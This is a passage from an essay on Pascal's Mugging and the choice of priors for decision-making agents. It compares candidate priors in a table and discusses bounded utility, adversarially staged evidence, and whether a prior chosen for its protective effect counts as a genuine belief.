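| Maximum entropy | if the information includes a suitable average | depends on the information | no | no | no | often |
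| Speed prior | not for lives simulated later | less so for slow worlds | no | disputed | no | yes, but far too slowly |
| Prior with a reflective oracle | no | yes, if the agent collects it | no | partly | yes | only in the limit |
| Worst case over a set of priors | no | depends on the set | partly | promises but not threats | in some versions | in special cases |
| Minimax regret over a set | no | depends on the set | partly | no | no | in special cases |
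| Policy chosen in advance | no | depends on the prior | depends on the prior | partly | partly | depends on the prior |

No row meets every requirement, and some requirements conflict. If utility is unbounded, finite expected utility conflicts with openness to evidence. Suppose an action can only bring gains, and the expected gain is $E$. The probability of gaining at least $X$ can then be no more than $E/X$, because otherwise those gains alone would contribute more than $E$ to the expected gain. This holds for every prior. If the agent expects to gain 100 units, it must give a gain of a googolplex units a probability of at most 100 in a googolplex, and no obtainable evidence could overcome that. Any agent with unbounded utility and modest expectations is in the position of Pascal's Muggle. Bounding utility removes the conflict but changes what the agent values.

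An agent that learns from evidence can be misled by evidence that an adversary has staged. Aryal and colleagues describe two slot machines whose chances of paying can change at every step, between 30% and 70% for the first and between 40% and 80% for the second. Their agent always plays the second machine, even if the first has paid more for a long time. They defend this on the grounds that an adversary could be making the first machine look attractive. If nobody is doing so, the agent is ignoring good evidence.

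Putting the priors of all universal machines into one set and choosing for the worst case avoids dependence on description, but it doesn't help the agent choose. For every action, some machine's prior makes hell the likely result, so all actions look about equally bad. The agent has to exclude some machines to get any advice, and that advice then depends on which ones it excludes.

Computability conflicts with having a complete model of the world. Gelb points out that an agent can't fully model a world that contains it and is more complex than it is. A prior that leaves out the truth may never come close to it. For example, suppose a predictor assumes that a coin has a fixed bias, but the coin produces 1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and so on. At the end of each run, the predictor gives a probability of about 2/3 to the side that has just come up, but the next run consists entirely of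 the other side. Infra-Bayesian hypotheses reduce this problem because they don't have to describe everything, but someone still has to choose which features they describe.

### Is such a prior still a belief?

Some defenders of a penalty on large promises choose it at least partly for how it affects the agent's behavior. *Notes on Pascal’s Mugging* aims to bound the agent's losses, and *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* looks for the most promising way to justify refusing the mugger.

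We can test whether such a probability is a belief by changing the stakes and keeping the evidence the same. Suppose a single magic power would let the mugger keep a promise of any size. He offers one person 1,000 units and another a million. If both use the prior based on regret, the first gives him a 1 in 1,000 chance of having the power and the second gives him 1 in a million. These probabilities are about the same power in the same man, so they can't both be correct.

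The size of a promise can be evidence about the person who makes it, but its effect should then depend on how often liars and honest people make such promises, not on what the listener stands to lose. Hanson's argument for the leverage penalty does better on this test because it makes a factual claim about how many people can have vast influence.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz suggests that rational priors are "robustly truth-conducive", meaning they would lead to true beliefs even if the world were somewhat different. A prior that gave probability 1 to everything that is true would be perfectly accurate in the actual world but badly wrong in others. On this view, a prior that protects the agent's wallet is justified only if it also makes the agent right more often. A strong suspicion of muggers would probably meet this standard, but the Muggle's refusal to believe the equations for dark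 energy would make her wrong in every world where they hold.

An agent may still have some choice of prior. Lopez-Wild argues in *Testing for Priors* that people are often unsure which prior best represents their beliefs, and develops a method for choosing among several plausible candidates. An agent who couldn't decide between $10^{-16}$ and $10^{-20}$ could cautiously pick the lower figure without misrepresenting her beliefs. This would protect her from a promise of $10^{18}$ units, but not from one of $10^{30}$. She couldn't honestly choose 1 in 3^^^^3 just because it would protect her from both.

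She could instead keep her probabilities and put the caution into her decision rule. Grünwald and Dawid show that, under fairly general conditions, a cautious rule and a suitably chosen prior can recommend the same action in a single decision. So we couldn't tell which she was using by watching her refuse the mugger once. The difference matters when someone else asks her how likely an event is. If she has lowered her probability of an asteroid impact to protect herself from people who exaggerate dangers, her answer will mislead an astronomer deciding where to point a telescope.
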